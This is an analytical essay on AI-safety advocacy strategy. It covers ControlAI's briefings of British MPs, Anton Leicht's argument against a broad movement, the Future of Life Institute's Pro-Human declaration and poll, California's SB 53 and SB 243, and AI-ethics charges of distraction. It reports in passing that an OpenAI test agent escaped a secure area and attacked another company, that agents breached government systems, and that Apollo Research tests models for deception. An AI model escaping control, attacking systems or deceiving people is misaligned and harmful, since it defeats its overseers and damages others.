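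In the same period, 33 MPs signed an early day motion, a formal statement of opinion that Parliament seldom debates. The motion, dated 3 February 2026, called on the government to restrict chatbots so that children could use them only where they were safe. The critic concluded that a fair number of MPs dislike AI and that 35 signatures against it are not hard to get. The Lords debates didn't impress the critic much either, since the house has little power and debates several subjects every working day.

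Alfour replied that he was trying to show that experts were wrong to call the subject too extreme for politicians, not to give a full account of ControlAI's effects. He said the critic had overlooked the briefings and the debates. He had also anticipated the complaint that a signature is not a regulation. He called it a fair point, but asked why people first responded to good news by looking for reasons to discount it.

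If the experts said, as he reports, that politicians would not listen to warnings about extinction, they were wrong, since more than a hundred heard them and signed. But he also accused people who test models or work on modest policies of avoiding the truth, and said his approach works better than theirs. He would need to compare his results with theirs to support that claim, and his critics' motives are not evidence for it.

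The critic's figure of 35 out of 650 MPs is unfair to ControlAI in one respect, because the group had not met most MPs. García Martínez reports 140 first briefings, 42% of them with MPs, or about 59. The 35 MPs who signed equal more than half that number, although some signed without a meeting. The critic's sample of five, however, looks more representative than its size would suggest. By lgonza's count, the briefings had led to 20 public statements about extinction risk by May. If each came from a different supporter, about one in six supporters had spoken publicly.

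The comparison lgonza makes with other British campaigns is less favourable to ControlAI than it appears. ControlAI gained about 94 lawmakers a year, roughly twice as many as Zero Hour, a small group that campaigns for a climate and nature bill. But ControlAI's total includes peers and members of the devolved legislatures, while two of the other campaigns counted only MPs, and the ranking changes when only MPs are compared.

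| Campaign | What it asked of MPs | MPs who agreed | Period | MPs per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Sign a statement on AI extinction risk and regulation | about 46 | 16 months | about 35 |
| Zero Hour | Back a climate and nature bill | 192 | 5½ years | about 35 |
| People's Pledge | Back a referendum on EU membership | 87 | 12 months | about 87 |
| The Big Ask | Sign a motion for a climate change law | 412 | 3½ years | about 118 |

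The other three campaigns dealt with subjects that Parliament already knew well, so ControlAI still did well to keep pace with Zero Hour. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask also shows how little a signature on a motion can mean, since nearly two-thirds of MPs gave one. A law did follow, but some 200,000 people had written to their MPs and more than 100 organisations had joined the coalition.

Comparing the 35 names with the 33 is a poor test of which message reaches politicians. ControlAI's statement probably takes more nerve to sign than a motion about children, because it mentions extinction and calls for binding rules. But its sentence about extinction only reports what experts have said, and an MP from the governing party can treat the rest as a reminder of the government's own promise. It is also unclear how many MPs were asked to sign the motion, how much work that took, or how many MPs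 signed both. The figures are evidence that some MPs will sign a statement that mentions extinction, but not that extinction attracts more MPs than children do.

In a fair test, the same people would brief MPs whom no group had approached, half of them about extinction and half about chatbots. They would ask every MP to support the same law on the most powerful AI, and researchers would record who spoke and voted for it.

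Without such a test, it is hard to separate the effect of ControlAI's message from that of everything else lawmakers were hearing. García Martínez herself says that the spread of sexual deepfakes led some parliamentarians to question whether existing law was adequate and to look more closely at AI. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an agent it was testing had escaped from a secure area and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. By November, when Lake was due to open the first debate in the Commons chamber on regulating advanced AI, agents had also breached government systems in Australia and the United States, according to Davies (2026), *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*. Lake had clearly done more than sign a statement, but by then he could also cite widely reported AI incidents.

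The critic shares Alfour's dislike of campaigns on current issues, which often seem to the critic like dishonest scaremongering. They disagree about whether blunt warnings achieve more than the patient technical and policy work that Alfour regards as avoidance. The evidence here suggests that the warnings and the work depend on each other. The speech by Lake that the critic found drew heavily on experiments by Apollo Research, which tests AI models for behaviour such as deception. Byrne (2026) records in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* that when Burnham called for a new conversation about AI on 30 November, he read to MPs from a letter by the government's AI Security Institute. The institute had warned him that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this appeared to be speeding up development.

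## The case against a broad movement, and the test of a wide coalition

Sherman wants to appeal to the public's worries about children and work, and Alfour wants to warn people about extinction, but Anton Leicht thinks AI safety groups should not build a popular movement at all. In September 2025, two weeks before Soares and Yudkowsky published their book, he argued in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that such a movement would soon drift away from catastrophic risk and damage the experts still working on it.

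In Leicht's view, the argument that humans could lose control of AI is complicated and has had plenty of publicity without becoming a political platform. Anyone who wants to build a broad movement must therefore appeal to something people already feel, such as fear for their jobs, concern for the environment or distrust of technology companies. The people who join will all dislike AI, but for different reasons.

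A broad coalition can hold together around one fixed demand, as the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union did. Leicht thinks AI safety has no such demand, because nobody knows much yet about which policies would prevent a catastrophe, and the best guess changes with the technology. Suppose a movement had formed to stop companies from using more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train a model. Companies have since found ways to improve models after the main training run and to get better answers by letting them compute for longer, so the limit would miss much of the danger. A policy specialist can quickly drop a demand like that, but people who have marched for it may feel betrayed. The demands that safety groups were making in 2025, such as transparency and protection for whistleblowers, were too small to draw people into street protests.

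Campaigners can change their demands more easily when everyone can see whether they are getting closer to the goal. Road-safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits, and justify each move by the number of people still dying on the roads. There is no such number for extinction risk, and nobody would notice if the chance of extinction fell from 10% to 5%. Campaigners might even celebrate a change that made things worse. If companies stopped releasing their most advanced models and used them only in their own laboratories, the danger could grow without the public seeing it.

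Leicht concludes that more popular causes will take the movement over. Members will have joined over jobs, discrimination or corporate power, and leaders who cannot explain what to ask for next will lose them to people who can. Legislators could easily satisfy a general wish for AI regulation with laws that do nothing about catastrophe. Opponents will blame expert organisations for the movement's excesses, especially if the same donors fund both, and will dismiss real public anger as astroturf.

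The claim about changing demands is the easiest to dispute. A commenter on Leicht's essay pointed out that much of the Brexit coalition had reunited under the same leader, with new demands and a story about elites who had thwarted the old demand. Populist movements may thrive on demands that keep growing, though the commenter added that this doesn't usually produce good policy.

A demand also doesn't have to mention a technical limit. Leicht wrote that AI safety had no overarching goal as ambitious as leaving the EU. Within weeks, the Future of Life Institute published a petition to prohibit the development of superintelligence, and the Center for AI Safety soon counted more than 50,000 signatures. That demand, like PauseAI's call for a halt, can stay the same while companies change how they train their models. But the problem Leicht foresaw would return when someone had to write the law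 and define superintelligence.

His point about invisible progress is harder to answer. Campaigners could count incidents in which AI agents escape their developers' control, but a fall in the count might mean that the agents had become either safer or better at hiding.

### Narrow groups instead of a movement

Leicht proposes that the public speak through separate organisations, each of which can credibly claim to represent one constituency's convictions. His example is Encode, a youth advocacy group that has made progress on legislation against child sexual abuse material. Other groups could speak for workers, or for artists who care about copyright. A group with one concern is harder to capture, and its mistakes do less damage to safety organisations because people don't see it as a safety organisation. It can still lend political weight to a particular safety policy when their interests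 align.

So Leicht accepts that present harms are politically useful, but he objects to safety groups gathering the people who care about those harms into a single movement. He would send the children's charity to the parents' meeting instead of the safety volunteer.

The proposal depends on the groups being sincere. If a donor who wants to slow AI down founds a parents' group, an artists' group and a workers' group, opponents can call all of them astroturf. A safety funder can avoid this by supporting existing groups, but those groups will have their own priorities and may never mention the most advanced models.

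Sherman replied angrily beneath Leicht's essay, asking whether any mass movement had ever succeeded "without the 'mass' part". He said a small group in San Francisco had no right to decide who knows about a danger to everyone's family. Leicht answered that he welcomes people who engage with the subject on their own and opposes only deliberately incubating a movement. He added that nobody needs to build a movement if Sherman is right about how readily people respond.

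That answer is too simple. The American civil rights movement had paid organisers, donors and training schools, and its members' grievances were still real. Evidence that members didn't hold the views their organisers attributed to them would discredit a movement, but that is a narrower worry than the one Leicht raises about building movements in general.

### Three ways to handle the job question

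In early 2025, when the first AI agents that could do office work were coming out, Leicht predicted in *AI Policy & Labor Politics* that jobs might come to dominate AI politics. Voters notice when they or their neighbours lose work, and they vote on it, and every major party already knows how to campaign on it. That January, when the heads of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank announced an enormous investment in data centres at the White House and talked about transforming science, journalists kept asking about employment. Leicht thought safety groups would have to choose among three responses.

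Safety advocates could ally with workers whose jobs are threatened by AI. They have already sought support from SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, for SB 1047, the failed California bill. Workers who want AI to slow down and researchers who want more time to make it safe can support the same delay. But the alliance makes it much harder to present safety as good for technology, and so to win over officials who came to government from the technology industry.

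AI safety advocates could ally with the disruptors, the companies and politicians who want AI to transform the economy. Many people in AI safety share that hope and disagree with the disruptors mainly about how dangerous the transition will be. The disruptors were also the people with influence in Washington in 2025. But if voters later turned on them over lost jobs, a new government might drop the safety policies along with the rest of their programme.

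Safety groups could instead stay neutral and offer technical proposals to whoever will listen. This protects them from a backlash against either side, but gives no politician a strong reason to fight for them. An international treaty or an enforced slowdown would put its supporters at too much political risk to pass quietly on expert advice. Neutrality is also hard to maintain, because one safety group that takes a side can make all the others look partisan.

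Leicht did not recommend any of the three. Later that year, Leicht wrote in *AI & Jobs* that politicians wanted to act on job losses but had no workable policy. Most Americans opposed a universal basic income, and the payments would leave people without the bargaining power that work had given them. Rules that keep AI out of certain occupations would slow companies down until they found a way around them. If safety groups joined the debate without better ideas, Leicht expected politicians to stop consulting them and adopt familiar measures, such as the limits on automation that American dockworkers had won.

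A campaigner who opens with jobs should therefore expect to be asked what she would do about them. A pause would be a partial answer. It would stop companies from building systems that could replace even more people, but it would not help workers whom existing models can replace.

McCoy of Humans First thinks Leicht's caution is typical of a community that avoids politics. McCoy told Transformer that Congress will pass laws on AI one way or another, and that organised constituencies will shape them. If the AI safety community stays away, McCoy said, "its concerns will be left out."

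This is a good reply to anyone who would stay out of the argument over jobs, but it is weaker against Leicht's own proposal, because a narrow group of parents or artists is also an organised constituency. McCoy and Leicht disagree about who will ask for rules against catastrophe once those groups are involved. McCoy expects allies to press one another's demands, while Leicht relies on the experts, with support from allies where their interests happen to overlap.

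### What the advertisements ask for

In 2026 the Future of Life Institute did much of what Leicht had advised against. It set out to build, with its own money, what it calls a pro-human movement of people with many different reasons for joining. If he was right to predict dilution, extinction risk should have faded from its message, its demands or both.

The "Protect What's Human" campaign began on 9 February in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. It could spend up to $8 million, according to *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* (Hardin, 2026), with $1.2 million of that for North Carolina, according to the local news site Cardinal & Pine (2026). One of the campaign's voices is Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot. She brought the first American lawsuit of its kind against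 a chatbot company. She speaks about children and predatory technology, and asks for AI to be put "back under human control before it's too late".

The two advertisements, "Wisdom" and "Hands", show children on bicycles, farmers running their hands over wheat, carpenters, and parents talking to their children. "Wisdom" is about whether the next generation will be able to think for themselves, and its narrator says that machines cannot raise children. "Hands" is about work. Its narrator says that tools made Americans faster and more capable but never replaced the people who held them, and that a machine cannot take pride in a hard day's work. According to Combs, the closing text reads "Protect what's human, regulate AI."

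The advertisements are thus entirely about children and jobs, and their demand is so weak that any law on AI would satisfy it. The published wording does not mention superintelligence or extinction. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's chief executive, went further than the advertisements when he spoke to Cardinal & Pine. He wanted outside testing before companies release an AI system, as with new drugs, and called this a "bare minimum". He also said there was "a matter of a year or two" to get a grip on the technology, and mentioned risks to "the human race as a whole".

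### What the declaration asks for

Conservatives, unions, churches and progressive groups drafted Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) in a series of workshops and agreed on it at a meeting in New Orleans. The institute published it on 4 March. It contains 33 principles under five headings. The preamble describes a "race to replace" people, first as companions and carers and then in most jobs and decisions. It lists dangers to childhood, prosperity and democracy, but does not mention extinction.

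The declaration's third principle, under the heading "Keeping Humans in Charge", would prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports going ahead. This demand repeats the institute's 2025 petition almost word for word. Nearby principles would require an off-switch on powerful systems and forbid designs that let AI copy itself, improve itself without human direction or resist shutdown.

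The demands about children are also strong. They would bar companies from exploiting children through emotional attachment or stunting their development, and would require companies to test chatbots before release for effects such as suicidal thoughts. Executives responsible for prohibited systems aimed at children would face criminal penalties, as would executives whose systems caused catastrophic harm, so the same principle of personal liability serves both causes.

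Jobs are prominent in the preamble, but the principles include little to protect them. The benefits of AI should be "shared broadly", and decisions about how AI transforms work need democratic support. Nothing in the text would stop an employer from replacing its staff. No principle specifically addresses sexual deepfakes, although one would require labels on AI content that people could mistake for human work.

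| Subject | The two advertisements | The declaration | Result in the institute's poll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children | A main theme, but no specific law | Bans on exploiting children; criminal penalties for executives | 77% agree with each |
| Jobs | A main theme, but no specific law | Shared benefits; democratic support for changes to work | 69% prefer preventing monopolies and sharing benefits |
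| Superintelligence | Not mentioned | A ban until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it | 69% agree |
| Deepfakes | Not mentioned | Labels on AI content | 77% agree |

Leicht's prediction therefore fits the message much better than the demand. The institute dropped extinction from its appeal to the public, but a coalition that included the American Federation of Teachers and the Congress of Christian Leaders accepted a ban on superintelligence. They had some idea of what they were accepting, since Aguirre told the New Orleans meeting that AI should stay centred on humans and that nobody should pursue superintelligence for its own sake, according to the G20 Interfaith Forum's *Keep the Future Human*.

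The word "replacement" makes this easier because it can describe a lost job, a chatbot that takes the place of a friend, or a machine that takes over from humans altogether, so a campaigner can move between them without changing the subject. But a teacher might object to the first two and think the third is fantasy, and the word alone wouldn't change her mind.

The institute was also reluctant to advertise the ban. Hardin's *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (2026) announced the declaration with Aguirre's remarks about harmed children, lost jobs and concentrated power. It gave the refusal of legal personhood to AI, the labels and the criminal penalties as examples of the declaration's principles, but not the ban. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) reports that Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, spoke at the launch about AI's opportunities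 and the race to replace.

### Eighty per cent in favour

The institute also commissioned a poll on the principles, and its results seem to contradict the claim that the public won't support strong measures. Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) surveyed 1,004 likely American voters online on 19 and 20 February. They chose between two descriptions of the future. In the first, AI serves people and doesn't replace them, humans stay in charge, children and privacy have strong protection, and companies answer for the harm they do. In the second, progress moves fast, government avoids heavy rules, safety comes mainly from engineering and real-world testing, and markets decide what works. Respondents preferred the first by 80% to 10%, and 73% of those who had voted for Trump chose it.

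The first description combines half a dozen things people like and mentions no cost, such as slower medical research or a Chinese lead. Someone who cared only about children's privacy would have chosen it. The separate question on superintelligence is more useful. Respondents read the declaration's demand for a ban, and 69% agreed, 9% disagreed and about a fifth did neither. This question also mentioned no drawback, and it is easy to accept a requirement for scientific agreement that something is safe.

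The pollsters weighted the answers heavily to match the electorate, which raised the margin of error to 4.7 percentage points, the same as for a simple random sample of about 435 people. A shift of a few points either way would not change any of the results above much.

Still, the poll weakens one argument for keeping quiet about superintelligence. People rank extinction last among their worries about AI, yet the ban came only eight points behind the principle against exploiting children. Voters can apparently support a precaution against something they seldom worry about, though the pollsters did not ask whether they would vote or protest over it. According to the announcement, the children's principle was the second most popular, but at least four others ranked above it in the published results, including the off-switch, which 83% supported.

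### What the allies did next

By December 2026 the Future of Life Institute listed 908 individuals and 313 organisations as signatories. PauseAI, ControlAI and Humans First had all signed, so groups that disagree about how to open a conversation could agree on a list of demands. Encode had also signed, although it was Leicht's example of a group that stays narrow.

Ben Cumming, the institute's head of communications, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that "this is the only issue where you've got Steve Bannon and Ralph Nader" on the same side. But signatories agree only with "the spirit" of the principles, a loose commitment. One of them, Mustafa Suleyman, runs AI at Microsoft and in 2025 set up a team there to build what he calls humanist superintelligence. He can presumably reconcile signing with that work by saying his version will be safe. The declaration does not by itself prevent anyone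 from building such a system, since someone who is building one can sign it.

The trade unions stated their priorities more directly when they signed. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, part of the main American union federation, attached its own statement, which said that work "must be central to any policy debate around AI" and listed eight policies, among them stronger bargaining rights, better training and copyright protection. The unions do not oppose the ban, but none of these policies concerns superintelligence. The institute also stressed the limitations of AI, which is in tension with the fear that AI will soon outperform everyone.

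Versions of the declaration aimed at a mass audience give the ban even less prominence. Ekō, which runs online petitions against large corporations, is collecting signatures for the declaration. Ekō's *Stop the Race to Replace Humans* (2026) leads with Elon Musk, Sam Altman and other billionaires, then turns to surveillance, addicted children and rising energy bills. The only hint of extinction is a line that AI should enrich humanity, "not wipe us out". In another version, Ekō's *Pro Human Declaration* (2026), signers endorse the five headings and see the word "superintelligence" only if they open the full text. Ekō hopes for a million signatures. If it gets them, a lawmaker could fairly reply that most signers had asked for humans to stay in charge, and offer something much milder than a ban.

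This is close to what Leicht predicted, though no ally took over. Each organisation chose the parts its own supporters would recognise.

Some politicians have instead moved from jobs to the strongest demand. The Future of Life Institute hosted a Pro-Human Assembly in Washington in September 2026 that brought together more than 650 people, according to its *Outreach projects*. Bernie Sanders warned there that AI could eliminate tens of millions of jobs. He then asked President Trump to negotiate a treaty with China that would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, according to Stan's *“Hit the brakes”* (2026). Steve Bannon wanted the president to act alone because Congress would take too long. Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause the next day.

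Sanders's speech is the best evidence that one political programme can combine concern about job loss with a superintelligence ban, but the coalition can't take all the credit for the speech. Transformer reports that Sanders met Soares and Yudkowsky in February, before the declaration came out, so he may have learned about the danger from people who insist on stating it plainly.

The Future of Life Institute still addresses superintelligence. Nine days after the assembly, Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, responded to calls at the United Nations to rein in the "superintelligence race". But the institute's work has also spread into areas largely unrelated to catastrophe. According to its announcement, Florida's governor directed state agencies in March to work with it on training crisis counsellors and on a form for reporting harm from companion chatbots. Such work may save lives and win support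 in Florida, but it takes time away from work on frontier AI. If capture happens, it is more likely to show in budgets and staff time than in the wording of a declaration, and less than a year is too short to rule it out.

### California's two laws

Leicht's warning about jobs included the wider claim that one popular issue can take headlines and legislative effort away from all the others. California's 2025 session is a partial test of this claim, because legislators there dealt with children, work and catastrophic risk in the same months.

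SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots to tell users who might think otherwise that they are talking to a machine, and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, operators must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue.

SB 53, the law on frontier AI, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The dangers it lists include an AI system evading its developer's control. Developers normally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident.

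Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the frontier AI bill, on 29 September and SB 243, which included protections for children, two weeks later. Concerns about children and jobs did not push the frontier bill off the agenda. Unions had campaigned hard for SB 7, which would have limited employers' use of automated systems to discipline and dismiss workers, but Newsom vetoed it that October.

So a legislature can take up a present harm and a catastrophic risk in one session. But California's legislators didn't have to trade one law for the other. The two were separate bills by different senators, and the state enacts hundreds of laws a year, so an extra bill on chatbots displaces little else. Congress passes far fewer laws, and a single AI bill there might have to include every group's demands. One issue is much more likely to crowd out another when negotiators must decide which demands to drop.

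The session also gives little support to the case for a broad movement. SB 53 predated the declaration and drew on a report by an expert group that Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047. Encode was one of the bill's official sponsors, the outside groups that help write and promote legislation in California. This fits Leicht's preference for expertise backed by small organisations, except that Encode was openly working on catastrophic risk as well as the concerns of young people.

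Both laws were modest, which made them easier to pass together. The stronger children's bill, AB 1064, would have barred companies from offering minors companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Despite parents' support for the bill, Newsom vetoed it on the day he signed SB 243. California adopted strict limits on neither chatbots nor frontier AI, so its experience doesn't show whether legislators would give up strict limits on frontier AI to get them on chatbots.

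In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order calling for a federal law to override many state laws on AI. The order exempted state protections for children from the proposal but made no such exception for laws on frontier developers. A bargain on those terms would let parents' groups keep most of what they had won in California but put SB 53 at risk. The wide coalition would then depend on whether those groups were willing to turn the bargain down.

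## The charge from AI ethics: distraction and co-optation

People in AI ethics had worked on present harms for years before safety groups began recruiting parents and unions, and many distrust the safety groups. They make three charges, which people on both sides often treat as one.

The distraction charge is that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. The resources charge is that money and political access go to people who fear extinction, at the expense of those who work on present harms. The co-optation charge is that extinction groups take up the causes of victims, such as women depicted in deepfakes or parents whose children have died, for a purpose the victims may not share.

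Critics can therefore accuse a safety group of neglecting present harms if it talks only about extinction, and question its motives if it opens with a teenager's suicide.

The complaints of distraction and co-optation are consistent. A critic can want more people to work on deepfakes and also want those people to be committed enough to continue if the risk of extinction vanished. Their motives would matter when a government offered a deal. A group that cared about deepfakes for their own sake would accept a good law against them, while a group that wanted to slow AI down might hold out for something the victims had never asked for.

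Campaigners' motives are hard to observe, but it is easier to see who chooses their demands. Megan Garcia, the bereaved mother who speaks for the "Protect What's Human" campaign, also endorsed the Future of Life Institute's declaration in her own name, so it would be odd to describe her as a prop. That argument does not apply to a victim whose story a campaigner took from a newspaper.

### The quarrel of 2023

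In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI labs to pause, for at least six months, the training of any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. More than 30,000 people signed. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) describes how the letter angered researchers who thought it put speculative risks ahead of harms the industry was already causing. According to Techdirt, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan called the long-term concerns valid but said people had "strategically deployed" them to divert attention from present harms.

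The tone got worse. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that a June editorial in *Nature* told people to stop talking about AI doomsday and called such talk "fearmongering". Häggström quotes Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of the AI Now Institute, dismissing extinction risk as "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". Some critics also had a personal grievance. They said that companies had punished people for raising the harms of algorithms, and that some of the same companies now professed concern about extinction.

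Häggström found that calls for the other side to be quiet came overwhelmingly from AI ethics, though he had expected them from both sides. Safety people, he found, almost never complained about AI ethicists' work. But it is easier to be generous about other people's work when one's own side is attracting the money and the headlines. Bristow and colleagues also record safety advocates who dismissed the critics' concerns as "pet issues".

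On 30 May 2023, the day Altman and others published their one-sentence statement on extinction, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) replied with *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* They argued that a reckless or malicious person using AI could do most of what people feared from a rogue AI, and do it much sooner. They also distrusted the signatories who ran AI companies, because the regulations those executives proposed would strengthen their own position. They wrote that these executives wanted to "both profit from bringing the people fire, and be trusted as the firefighters".

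Lazar and colleagues argued that if the signatories thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the company heads among them should shut down their data centres and hand everything over to governments. If the signatories thought the danger was further off and depended on some unpredictable scientific advance, then harms already under way were more urgent. Lazar and colleagues believed most signatories held the second view. They also asked why anyone should trust society to handle future AI if it wouldn't do the hard work of handling existing AI.

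The dilemma is still awkward for company heads, but much less so for ControlAI or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which do want governments to stop companies from building such systems. The assumption that runaway AI was far off is also weaker now that an OpenAI agent has escaped from a secure test area and attacked another company.

Lazar and colleagues thought extreme risks should be part of the conversation without dominating it, and they wanted institutions that would reduce existing risks and be ready for new ones. Their approach is close to that of Trippenbach and colleagues, who want to use laws against everyday harms to build lasting oversight of AI companies.

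### AlgorithmWatch's case

The European advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, which investigates how AI affects people's rights, updated the critics' case in September 2025. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say they take long-term risks seriously. They criticize effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good using evidence and calculation, and longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate our decisions.

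AI ethics critics object mainly to the arithmetic used to prioritize extinction risk. It relies on a probability that is a matter of opinion, since there are no past cases of superintelligence to estimate it from, and it leaves out rights and dignity because they are hard to quantify. If AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction, and ten trillion people would otherwise live in the future, the expected loss is 100 billion lives. That is about twelve times the number of people alive today, so no harm limited to the present could be as large.

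Loi and colleagues also think longtermists overlook slower routes to disaster. Violations of human rights could erode democracy, and a world with weaker democracies could fail to cooperate against the threats longtermists fear. They also think worrying about extinction is convenient for AI companies. If superintelligence never escapes control, a company has lost nothing by worrying about it, and if it does, profits no longer matter. Answering for discrimination or for the water its data centres use would cost the company much more.

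This criticism applies well to a company that funds safety research while it keeps building AI, but poorly to a campaign to make superintelligence illegal, which would cost the companies a great deal. The same is true of their complaint that people who talk about superintelligence treat its arrival as inevitable and so never ask whether anyone should build it, since PauseAI and ControlAI exist to argue that nobody should.

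The fear of extinction does not depend on longtermism either. If Evan Hubinger of Anthropic is right to put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, the expected loss is more than 800 million people who are alive now, and a parent can care about that without a theory about future generations. AlgorithmWatch could reply that Hubinger's figure is just another opinion. The two sides would then be arguing about how likely the danger is, a question that arguments about distraction cannot settle and that Bristow and colleagues identify as one of the root differences between them.

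AlgorithmWatch's paper doesn't advise civil society groups about alliances. In the passage that comes closest, AlgorithmWatch grants that work on present harms and long-term safety research could in theory inform each other, but says "genuine dialogue remains impossible" while longtermist frameworks dominate. This seems to rule out a partnership with a longtermist foundation, though not obviously one with a volunteer who is afraid for her children.

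Some critics distrust longtermism because of its origins. Crary (2026), in *Doing good in an age of big tech and declining democracy*, traces it to Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. Transhumanists hope to use technology to transcend the human condition. This history doesn't make longtermism false, but it helps explain why some people in AI ethics doubt that safety groups are on the side of ordinary humans. The Future of Life Institute has now publicly taken the opposite side from the transhumanists. It wrote the preamble to the Pro-Human AI Declaration, according to *Keep The Future Human*, a document from the New Orleans meeting, and the text condemns an "influential fringe" that advocates altering or replacing humanity.

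### Testing distraction on 10,800 people

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether reading about extinction makes people care less about present harms. They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three online experiments in 2024, with different participants in each. The February experiment had 3,000 Americans, the May experiment had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the June experiment had 4,800 Americans.

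The researchers assigned participants to one of four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read five about AI's immediate dangers, and another five about its benefits. The control group read none. The headlines were real ones that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times*, so that style differences would not affect the answers.

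Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be. If extinction talk distracts people, those who had read about existential risk should have rated immediate harms lower.

| What participants rated | Study and scale | Effect of extinction headlines, in points | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|
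| AI's capability to cause existential harm | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Study 2, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
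| Impact of immediate harm | Study 2, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A low P value means that chance alone would rarely produce an effect that large, and researchers usually look for one below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their P values because they were testing many hypotheses at once, which makes a few false positives likely.

The headlines worked, in that people who read about existential risk came to think AI more capable of causing it.

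Only one of the seven effects on immediate harm was negative. In Study 2, people's ratings of how serious the impact of such harms would be fell by 0.42 points. The fall just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and it is the best evidence for distraction in the paper.

Study 3 did not reproduce it. The published figures imply, with 95% confidence, that any fall was no more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale. But Study 3 had no British participants, so the headlines may have had a different effect in Britain.

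Participants in every group rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones. This is reassuring for an advocate who wants to open with extinction, because the message apparently doesn't reduce the public's sympathy for deepfake victims.

Some readers have concluded more than the experiments show. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a typical example, treats them as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". But participants read five headlines once and could give every harm a high rating, while an editor with one front page or a minister with one bill has to choose between harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) interprets the result better, counting it as evidence against distraction in individuals while leaving open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

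### Money and lawmakers' time

An earlier analysis did look at institutions. In late 2023, someone who works in AI governance, and is closer to AI safety than to AI ethics, checked what had happened to AI ethics since the risk of extinction from AI made the news that spring. Google searches for "algorithmic bias" and for the AI Now Institute had gone up, and well-known critics such as Whittaker were gaining Twitter followers at least as fast as before.

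The analyst also used a simple statistical model to separate interest in extinction from interest in AI generally. More searches about extinction were associated with more searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, and with fewer about copyright. Most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. The analyst admitted that the model surely left out other causes. Häggström thinks the results suggest that AI ethics gained substantially in 2023, though he says they cannot establish the cause. He also cites an experiment by Friedrich in which people who had first read about AI safety were more supportive of work on AI ethics.

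Grants rose too. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, or about $440,000 a year, up from about $114,000 a year under its previous grant in 2021. In November 2023 ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms.

All of this happened in the year after ChatGPT appeared, when interest in AI generally was growing, so AI ethics might have grown even faster if nobody had mentioned extinction. Foundations also take months to decide on grants, so some of the money may reflect decisions from before the spring.

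The charge about resources can be true even if safety groups diverted no money from AI ethics. Loi and colleagues report that Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in effective altruism, has directed $336 million to AI safety research. That is a large disparity, but the money was diverted only if it would otherwise have gone to AI ethics. Donors who give because they fear extinction might well have funded work on pandemics instead. Settling the question would require tracking whether donors who once funded work on present harms switched to AI safety.

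Both camps are also very small compared with the industry. Rogers, Ostarek and Nadel (2025) estimate in *AI in on the march* that civic safety initiatives of all kinds receive less than 0.1% of global AI funding.

As an example of political access, AlgorithmWatch cites a fellowship funded by Open Philanthropy that placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. The example shows that a foundation can get someone into an office that shapes AI policy, but not what the adviser recommended or that an expert on discrimination lost the place.

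The evidence about lawmakers' time is mixed. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses, and Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, called it comprehensive. The British government's AI Safety Summit a few days later fits the critics' account better, because three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to extinction. The organisers said that existing international processes and national governments were better placed to handle bias and misinformation.

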